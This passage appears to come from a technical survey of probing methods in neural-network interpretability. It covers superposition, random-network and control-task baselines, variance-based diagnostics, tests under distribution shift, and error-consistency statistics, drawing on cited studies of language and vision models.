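A researcher trains a probe for feature 1 on inputs containing only two combinations of features. Features 1 and 2 together give the activation (1.6, 0.8), and features 2 and 3 together give (−0.2, 1.4). The largest-margin probe points along (3, −1). The two activations score 4 and −2, so the threshold is 1. When features 1 and 3 occur together for the first time, the activation is (0.2, 0.6). This scores 0, which is below the threshold, so the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as off.

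Removing the confound in the training inputs, where feature 1 was on exactly when feature 3 was off, would not solve the problem. Without feature 1, there are four possible activations: nothing on, feature 2 alone, feature 3 alone, or both. These are the corners of a square, and (0.2, 0.6), the activation for features 1 and 3 together, lies inside it. No straight line can separate a point inside a square from all four corners, so no linear probe for feature 1 is right on every combination. A decoder given the three directions can still tell whether feature 1 is on, because the seven allowed combinations all have different activations.

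This relies on features being fully on or off. If their strengths could vary, feature 2 at 0.6 and feature 3 at 0.2 would also give (0.2, 0.6), and nobody could tell the two cases apart without more dimensions. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a few active features from a small number of measurements, show that a non-linear method needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions if at most k of m features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) to be accurate on every combination of active features. For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts these figures at about 920 and 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two, but the figures are rough because the formulas omit constant factors.

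The higher requirement comes from the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 active features all shift a probe's score the same way, the interference is about 100/64, or 1.6, which is larger than the probe's target signal of 1. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel and leave about √100/64, or 0.16. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that with random feature directions, on the order of k log m dimensions suffice for linear readout to succeed with high probability on any given set of active features.

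Superposition needn't cause trouble on typical inputs, but it can when unusual combinations of features produce interference that adds up. A distribution shift could make those combinations common. A trained network's feature directions also aren't random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they often occur together. That overlap helps a probe for Christmas on most texts, but not on a text about Christmas in July.

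### Probes and sparse coding on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well different methods work on new combinations of features. They simulated activations with known feature directions, trained each method on data that lacked certain combinations, and tested it on those combinations. The task was to predict whether one feature had a strength above 0.5.

Besides a linear probe, they tried two ways of recovering the features first and then fitting a linear classifier to the recovered strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions, together with an encoder that converts any activation into a few feature strengths in a single step. Per-sample sparse coding has no fixed encoder. For each activation, it searches for the strengths z that minimise

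½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the directions in the dictionary. The first term makes the chosen features add up to the activation, and the second, a penalty on the sum of their absolute strengths, keeps the number of active features small.

When sparse coding used the true directions, it was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. Its classifier was trained on the same limited set of combinations as the linear probe, so the gaps in the training data can't by themselves explain why the linear probe did worse. With up to about 500 features, sparse coding that had to learn its dictionary from the activations was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more features, it failed to learn a good dictionary and was less accurate than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear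 probe at any size.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the autoencoders' dictionaries. When they kept an autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a fresh search for each activation, the results hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. In the conference proceedings abstract, they instead blame the encoder and report that a fresh search helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The experiments in the full text support blaming the dictionaries.

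The differences were much smaller on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. Across eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. These tests didn't withhold any combinations, because no public benchmark does so for natural text. The simulations show that superposition can make a linear probe fail on new combinations, but there is little reason yet to think that superposition explains why probes fail on real models.

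### Flexible probes that compute the answer themselves

If a linear probe fails and the network succeeds, researchers can try a more flexible probe. The usual objection is that such a probe may compute the property itself rather than read it from the network. Nanda points out in the blog post on Othello that a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and then work out the board. This is a serious worry for language models because their activations determine the exact input text, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved.

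The non-linear Othello probes probably did a little of the computation themselves. Nanda suspects that they read whose turn it was and whose disc was on the square, then combined the two to get the disc's colour. Before the linear result, Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg thought the network's representation was itself non-linear.

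Li and colleagues found that their non-linear probes did badly on a network with random weights, so the probes relied on something that training had put into the activations. They also altered activations until a probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. But this intervention couldn't show whether the network stored colour or ownership. On any given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, so the predicted moves would change in the same way in either case.

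Linear probes can also do some of the computation themselves. Apart from the four central squares, which are never empty, an Othello square is empty until someone plays there, so a weighted sum of the moves is enough to determine whether it is empty. Nanda and colleagues' probe did this with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step, which collects information from earlier moves. This shows that the network has gathered the moves by that point, but not that it has computed which discs they flipped.

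The objection is weaker against the sinusoidal probe. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings so that each number had another number's vector, the probe's accuracy on unseen numbers fell to zero. The probe can't impose a wave pattern on arbitrary vectors, so the regularity must come from the embeddings.

The reader that gets parity from a circle of digits, by contrast, does compute parity. It identifies the digit from the activation, then looks it up in its own list of even digits. A network that answers parity questions from such a circle must do some equivalent work in its later layers, after which a linear parity probe may succeed. When a linear probe fails at one layer, it is therefore worth training new probes at later layers before concluding that the network uses a non-linear code for the property.

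A flexible probe's success can also help researchers find a better description of what the network stores. In the Othello network, the non-linear probe could recover the colours of the pieces, and the search for a simpler explanation led researchers to label the pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead. With those labels, a linear probe was more accurate than the non-linear probe had been on colours, and researchers could use its directions to change the network's moves.

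## Why accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence

Most of the probes described so far scored well on held-out inputs that resembled their training inputs, including many that later failed on unfamiliar ones. A high score doesn't even show that the network has learned anything, because a linear probe can read many properties from the activations of a wide enough network while its weights are still random.

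### What random weights can provide

Suppose each input is a number x between −1 and 1, and a researcher wants a probe to output x². No linear function of x comes close. She passes x through 500 units with random weights, each outputting a wave, cos(w_i·x + b_i). None of the units computes x², but a weighted sum of enough waves can follow any smooth curve, so least squares will find weights that let the probe combine the units' outputs into almost exactly x².

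Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, turn this into a proposition, building on older work on random features. Informally, if a property is a smooth enough function of the input, then a wide enough random network will almost certainly have activations from which some linear probe can read the property, with as small an average error as one likes. The number of random units that suffices is

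d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

where k is the number of properties, K is the largest output a unit can give, R measures how complicated the properties are as functions of the input, ε is the average squared error the researcher will accept, and δ is the chance of failure she will accept. For one property with K = 1, R² = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, a thousand units are enough.

The proof treats the random units as a sample. A smooth property equals an average, over all possible random weights, of a unit's output times some coefficient. A network with d random units provides d terms of that average, and using only those terms gives an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d for each property. The error shrinks as d grows for the same reason that a poll becomes more precise with more respondents.

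If a property depends on the input in an intricate way, R can be so large that no practical width is enough. The proposition also guarantees only that a good probe exists, not that training on 2,000 examples will find it. It bounds the average error over a single distribution of inputs, so a probe on a random network can score very well on held-out inputs from that distribution, but the proposition gives no reason to expect the probe to work on any others.

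### Random networks as a control

One check is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this check into a significance test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using a standard analysis.

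The test trains probes on B copies of the network, each with new random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

One test case was the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but a comparison with 100 copies of BERT with random weights couldn't distinguish any layer from a random network. The later layers did show an upward trend. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so the average activation over a review presumably preserves a good deal of information about which words it contains, and a word like "awful" reveals the sentiment.

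Comparison with a random copy may be too strict a test of whether information is present. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers also contain the information, because much of it is available from the word itself and remains after random processing.

The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. *Dead Salmons* probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of places, keeping its embeddings and randomising only the layers after them. Probes reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, so most of what a probe finds in the last layer was already available in the embeddings.

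### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented a task that a probe can only learn by rote. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew the label for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. They defined selectivity as

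selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise.

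Selectivity can also separate networks that accuracy can't. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for the linear probe.

| Activations | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network. But the second-layer probe is worse at memorising words, so it probably relies more on information ELMo has computed about how each word is used in its sentence.

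Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the probe has to recognise the word before it can recall the label. This seems to have produced a misleading result in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The paper's method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task. That score made it look like the least selective method tested, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids control tasks by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs more bits, even if it ends up equally accurate.

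Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning will help a model recover an answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

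These controls do little to rule out the confounds described earlier. If all favourable film reviews are long and all unfavourable ones are short, a probe that detects length will score perfectly with the real labels and at chance with shuffled ones, because shuffling also destroys the link between length and label. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for parity scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels reached almost 100%. That is good evidence that the real probes weren't fitting noise, but a confound would have produced the same gap.

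### A smaller model that lacks the behaviour

A probe that predicts what a model is about to do may only be detecting what kind of prompt the model has received. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested for this using a second model. He gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly objectionable framing, such as a message with an unkind premise. For 42 of them, it asked for clarification instead of answering. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which requests these were with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5. From layer 16 onwards, the probe beat all 200 versions trained on shuffled labels.

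He then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had never produced any of these responses. This probe reached 0.72, about 60% of the larger model's margin over guessing, probably because the requests that led to questions were more ambiguous. The other 14 points might reflect the larger model's decision. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that they might also come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

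The word-count classifiers described earlier are a still simpler baseline, because they don't use a model's activations. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. One such probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on a collection where the training texts were older than the others. But classifiers that don't use the model can also do well on collections split by date, since topics and style change over time. When both groups of texts came from the same dataset, the probe's AUROC was close to chance, at 0.540 for texts used once in training and 0.519 for texts used twice.

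Subtracting a baseline adds the baseline's own uncertainty. Braun's test corrects for surface differences between the two groups. One result looked significant at p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 once he accounted for how much the correction varied.

### Three diagnostics

The controls above compare one probe's score with another's. Kutluozen and colleagues instead measure how much of the variation in activations the probed properties account for, and whether the probe's directions persist when conditions change.

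Their first diagnostic, reverse predictivity, runs the regression backwards. Let z be the vector of properties. An ordinary probe predicts z from the activation h, while the reverse probe predicts h from z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants, h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over inputs. The idea comes from *Reverse Predictivity*, which tests whether the activity of macaque neurons can predict the activations of artificial networks, and vice versa.

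A few properties can only account for so much variation. If r of them vary independently, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the activations' d principal components, the ceiling is

R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Dividing R²_rev by C_r makes networks easier to compare.

The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, is the average share of each leading component that the properties predict:

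SC = (1/r) · (R²₁ + … + R²_r)

where R²_i comes from predicting the i-th principal component from z. The third is transfer: train the probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and test it under another.

The film reviews show how the first two work. Suppose the network stores opinion with strength 1 and length with strength 2, along perpendicular directions, and that opinion and length are now unrelated. A linear probe can read opinion perfectly, but opinion accounts for only 1 of the 5 units of variance, so R²_rev is 0.2. The ceiling is 0.8, because the leading component accounts for 4 of the 5 units. That component is length, which opinion doesn't predict, so SC is 0. If the network also stores 100 unrelated features with strength 1, R²_rev drops to 1/105, even though the probe for opinion is still perfect.

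### A simulation with known properties

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on a small simulation. Each input was a point in a square, described by two coordinates. They passed it through 256 fixed random waves and then through a two-layer network, which they either left random or trained so that a linear readout could recover the coordinates. They trained some of the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

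Probes on the random networks recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the width reached about 100. At a width of 1,024, forward R² was 1.000 for trained networks with and without weight decay, but reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. Reverse R² for random networks levelled off at about 0.2.

Weight decay, like the penalty on a probe's weights, penalises the large weights needed to read low-variance directions. This probably leads the network to store the coordinates along high-variance directions. With weight decay, the top two components held 99.57% of the variance.

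The other two diagnostics were worse at distinguishing trained from random networks. Spectral concentration for random networks rose with width, from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024. Probes trained near the centre of the square and tested further out did nearly as well on wide random networks as on trained ones. They also did about as well on trained networks without weight decay as on those with it, even though reverse R², the share of variance explained, was lower without it.

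### The same scenes in two styles

To study real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes containing four people and two animals. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western, using the same description of where everything goes. The probes predicted 12 position coordinates from the activations of DINOv3-B/16, an image network trained without labels.

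| Measure | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling (underwater style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within a style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first four rows use the network's summary vector for the whole image, and the last two use an average over image patches. The forward R² for random weights depends heavily on the probe's penalty. Tuning the penalty raised it to 0.66, because random activations vary much less than trained ones and a fixed penalty affects them more. The reverse R² hardly changed.

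The trained network falls between the simulation's two extremes. Positions explain far more of its variance than they do with random weights, but only about a third as much as at the ceiling.

Kutluozen and colleagues emphasise that the gap in correlation between trained and random networks is as large across styles (0.42) as within one (0.41). This suggests that training produced position directions that the two styles partly share. But the change of style lowered the probe's correlation from 0.91 to 0.65, so the share of variance it explained fell by about half, from 83% to 42%. The experiment doesn't show whether the network itself handled the change any better, because it didn't test the network on reporting positions.

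They use correlations here because the transferred probes had a meaningless R² of −58.8. Activations vary by different amounts in the two styles, and the researchers had only aligned their averages. If a probe's predictions have the right average, a correlation ρ with the true values and s times their spread, then

R² = 2sρ − s²

With ρ = 0.5 and s = 8.2, R² is about −59, although the predictions still track the positions moderately well. A wrong scale, like a misplaced threshold, can give a useful direction a very low score. When the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the images in the new style, R² rose to 0.16 for transfer one way and 0.31 for transfer the other way, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights.

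High scores on these diagnostics don't show that a network has learned anything either. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of simple objects against plain backgrounds, forward R² was 0.96 for both the trained DINOv3 and random versions of it, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the random ones. The probed properties account for most of the variation in the pixels of these images (reverse R² is 0.84), so a random network that roughly preserves its input will score well.

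### Small directions that decide the output

A probe can also score low even when it has found exactly what the network uses. In the film-review example, reverse R² was 0.2 and spectral concentration was 0, but the network's answer could still depend entirely on the opinion direction.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to output two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly non-linear. It output both perfectly on held-out inputs, using the same kind of linear readout of the last hidden layer. Yet the easier, linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the non-linear one for only about 5%. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance.

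In language models, the share of variance that a component explains can also depend on a few unusual activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one principal component explains 96.66% of the variance of GPT-2's activations, but only 3.89% when the first position in each text is excluded. In Pythia-160M, the same exclusion only lowers the share from 92.41% to 88.16%, so it isn't a general remedy.

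Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, restricted GPT-2's middle layers to their highest-variance directions. Eight of the 768 dimensions held about 95% of the variance, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions, which held about 99.9% of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145. The unusual first position probably explains much of the concentration of variance, but GPT-2's predictions still depend on directions that contribute almost nothing to the total. How much a direction matters depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it, and none of the three diagnostics measures that response.

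## Testing the probe on new inputs against the network's own answers

A probe can pass all of these controls and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. To find out whether it keeps following the network there, a researcher has to give both of them the same new inputs and compare their answers. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a shift that separates the property from the features most likely to stand in for it. If the favourable film reviews in training were long, the new reviews should include short favourable ones.
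2. Check that the network still gets the task right on the new inputs, and that its answers there depend on the property.
3. Run the original probe with its layer, direction and threshold unchanged, and report both accuracy and AUROC.
4. Train a fresh probe on some of the new inputs, at the same layer and position, and test it on the rest.
5. Compare the original probe's errors with the network's, one input at a time.

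The table covers the cases in which the network succeeds on the new inputs.

| Original probe | Fresh probe | What this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AUROC and accuracy | Works | The probe read only a feature that this shift separates from the property | The probe reads a confound that survived the shift, or the network ignores its direction |
| Good AUROC, poor accuracy | Works | The direction has stopped tracking the property | The threshold needs resetting |
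| Poor AUROC | Works | The activations lack the information | The network uses another direction, or uses this one for a different variable |
| Poor AUROC | Fails | The original direction still tracks the property | The information is elsewhere, in a non-linear form, or too hard to learn from so few examples |

If the network fails on the new inputs too, the probe's failure is no evidence that the two have parted ways.

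When the probe predicts a quantity, its score can also fall because the new data contain less information. *How High Is 0.6?* trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, the network had to infer how much their true effects varied, which the input didn't state. On new data where sampling error mattered more, a probe's R² for the studies' total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best possible prediction from the whole input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the best prediction from the sampling errors alone rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the available range that the probe recovered was therefore

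(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the shift
(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it

The activations therefore kept all the information that was still available in the data. But the network's own estimates got worse, with an error more than twice the lowest achievable, so a researcher who skipped the second step could have blamed the probe for a difficulty the network also had.

### Choosing what to hold out

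The mildest split keeps some entities out of the probe's training data. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran place names through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token. For Llama-2-70B, the R² on unseen places was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.36 for places in New York City.

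Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could score well even if the model had no map. Suppose the model has only a separate direction e_c for each country c, and every place in that country has the activation e_c. A probe with

w = Σ latitude(c) · e_c

gives each place the latitude of its country's centre. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from its labels.

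The researchers held out one whole country at a time when training the probe. If the model had only a separate direction for each country, the probe would give no weight to the missing country's direction and would put all its places at the same default position, regardless of where the country was. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs and periods of history. They measured error as the share of other entities whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5.

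| Llama-2-70B probe | Error, random split | Error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|
| World, by country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States, by state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City, by borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures, by century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, by decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines, by year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes for time lost little accuracy. The error for countries more than doubled but stayed far below the error from guessing, and the New York probe did only a little better than guessing. The probes tended to place a held-out country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that features for membership in a broader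 group could produce the same pattern. For example, a direction for "in Europe" would place a held-out France somewhere among its neighbours.

These scores measure only the probe's performance. Holding out France removes it from the probe's training data but not from Llama's, which includes a great deal about France. To compare the probe with the network, a researcher would also need to ask Llama where the places are.

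Another kind of split tests new combinations of familiar elements. In one test from SCAN, a dataset of written commands, the word "jump" appears in training only on its own, and the test commands combine it with other words. Neuroscientists use a similar test on brain recordings, called cross-condition generalisation. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task with several variables. They trained decoders, the equivalent of probes, on some of the task's conditions and counted a variable as abstract if its decoder also worked in the others.

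In a cross-condition test, we would train an opinion probe on film reviews and test it on restaurant reviews, then do the reverse. In the earlier example of a network that stores opinion, subject and their product with strengths α, β and γ, the opinion probe transfers if α is larger than γ. With α = β = 2 and γ = 1, an opinion probe transfers between subjects and a subject probe transfers between opinions. A linear probe can still read the product, because the product has its own direction. Bernardi and colleagues found that several variables were abstract in brain areas and in simulated networks, yet a linear classifier could also decode many others. So a network can have a direction that transfers without discarding other information.

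Such directions can emerge through learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a task in which colours signalled one of two contexts, blue or green in one set of stimuli and pink or khaki in another. Early in training, neurons' context preferences in one set were not significantly correlated with their preferences in the other (−0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other.

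Linear decoders can transfer between two codes that overlap little. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons while people steered an avatar to chase moving prey. The ten main components of the neurons' maps of the avatar's position explained 70.7% of the variance in those maps, but only 12.4% of the variance in the maps of the chosen prey's position. Even so, linear decoders for one agent's position transferred to others.

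### Syntax without meaning

A researcher can also keep the property fixed and remove other clues to it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, did this for probes that predict a sentence's grammatical structure from the activations of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In an ordinary sentence, meaning partly reveals the structure, since "ate" is more likely to go with "cake" than with "Tuesday". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained the probes on ordinary sentences. In the test sentences, they kept the correct structure but replaced many words with invented ones that had the right grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky".

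One probe was scored by the percentage of links between words that it identified, and its score fell by 15.4 points on average. It still scored 20.4 points higher on BERT than on a baseline that included only each word and its position. The other probe predicted how many links separate each pair of words. Its lead over a baseline that did not use the words fell by 53% for BERT and 77% for RoBERTa. With GPT-2 it scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

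The probes evidently used meaning as well as grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about the language models, because the weakness might be in the probes. They wanted to train new probes on nonsense sentences but didn't have enough invented words. They also didn't test whether the models themselves could handle the nonsense. A researcher could do that by checking whether BERT still gives a singular verb a higher probability than a plural one after an invented singular noun. If it did, and a probe trained on nonsense sentences worked too, the weakness would be in the original probe.

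Invented words also produce unusual token sequences, so this shift changes more than meaning. Changing the drawing style while keeping every position the same, as Kutluozen and colleagues did, has the same problem. Few shifts change only one thing, so it helps to try several.

### Comparing errors one input at a time

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can be wrong about different inputs. Suppose a probe and a network each get 900 of 1,000 new inputs right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the inputs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will match on being right or wrong 82% of the time by chance. Chance agreement rises quickly with accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives a figure of 90.5% for two independent observers who are each 95% accurate.

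Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the two classifiers err on exactly the same inputs. For the 1,000 inputs:

| Shared errors | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement | κ |
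|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 890 | 90 | 20 | 98% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 810 | 10 | 180 | 82% | 0 |
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 80% | −0.11 |

The probe and the network are each 90% accurate in every row, so reporting only their accuracies would hide the difference between rows. The agreement column shows how often the probe and the network give the same answer. This includes inputs that both get wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

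*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate classifiers as the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it answered the rest independently. A κ of 0.89 corresponds to copying 89% of the answers.

Unfortunately, κ works worst when the network is nearly always right, which is the situation of most interest here. If the network makes no errors at all and the probe makes some, κ is 0 however good the probe is. Unequal accuracies also limit it. Suppose the network gets 950 inputs right and the probe 600. Even if the probe repeats all 50 of the network's errors, they agree on only 650 inputs, and

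κ = (0.65 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.15

It is more informative to report that the probe repeated all of the network's errors, when it would have repeated 40% of them by chance. Klein and colleagues recommend a test set on which the reference classifier is right half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied answers whatever the other classifier's accuracy. A researcher could build one by sampling equal numbers of inputs that the network gets right and wrong. She would still need many inputs, because the 95% interval for κ was about 0.2 wide in simulations with 400. She can estimate the interval for her own data by resampling the inputs with replacement many times and recalculating κ each time.

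A high κ doesn't prove that the probe reads what the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues point out that quicksort and mergesort produce identical output by different methods. Separate systems can also make similar errors because some inputs are hard. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks' errors were more alike than different people's errors were, even though the networks had no access to one another's activations.

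Mislabelled data can also raise κ. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and the probe and the network both give the true answer on those inputs. Each also makes 50 genuine errors on other inputs. If those genuine errors are unrelated, the two will still share about 53 apparent errors, and κ will be about 0.47. One safeguard is to calculate κ between the network and a classifier that has no access to its activations, such as one using word counts. Only agreement above that level is evidence of a specific link between the probe and the network.

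### Simplified networks that match only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) give the closest direct demonstration of the problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified part of a network, rather than training probes, and checked whether the simplified version still made the same predictions as the original.

They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 open at once. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening partners. The networks got all of these right on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and nearly all of them right on new patterns. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training,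 they got about 75% right.

The networks' first layer seemed to compute the depth at each position, meaning the number of brackets still open. The second layer seemed to use the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket through attention. In attention, the network compares a vector for the current position (a query) with vectors for earlier positions (keys) and takes the most information from the position whose key matches best.

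Friedman and colleagues took the queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions along which they varied most. With 4 of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly, the simplified network's predictions often differed from the original's. Clustering the queries and keys and replacing each with its cluster's centre produced a similar gap.

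Their explanation is that the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost precision about the depth itself. Matching brackets always have the same parity, so in a short sequence parity may be enough to pick out the right bracket, but it isn't when brackets at depths 1, 3 and 5 are all still open. An 8-dimensional version also failed on some sequences at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

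Another simplification produced the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the single best match, whereas the original gives a little to other positions. The simplified version closely matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. Someone who studied it in place of the original would have overestimated how well the network generalises.

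The test on familiar patterns, however, was unusually easy. Long patterns almost never repeat, so the test contained only sequences of up to 30 brackets, much shorter than most training sequences. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sequences at random from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost the same as on the long sequences with new patterns. An ordinary random split would therefore have exposed the failure. The simplified networks also did worse on short sequences with new patterns, so length doesn't fully explain the failure.

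Friedman and colleagues found a milder gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They simplified one attention head (a unit that carries out one such comparison) at a time. When the original network's prediction was correct, the simplified network's prediction matched it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because other features of human-written code help to predict the brackets.

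The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. One head seemed to copy repeated names. Reducing its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages.

These experiments simplified one component at a time in small models and did not test probes. But a penalty on a probe's weights also favours directions along which activations vary a lot. A probe could therefore miss weakly stored information too, and do well until it is tested on inputs where the network depends on that information.

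### A probe that transfers and a probe that shares the network's mistakes

Sometimes a probe still works after the change. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B on sums such as "327+471=". Some of their error detectors combined two probes, one to predict the hundreds digit the model was about to write and one to predict the correct digit. These detectors reported an error when the two predictions differed. Most of their detectors were over 90% accurate on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

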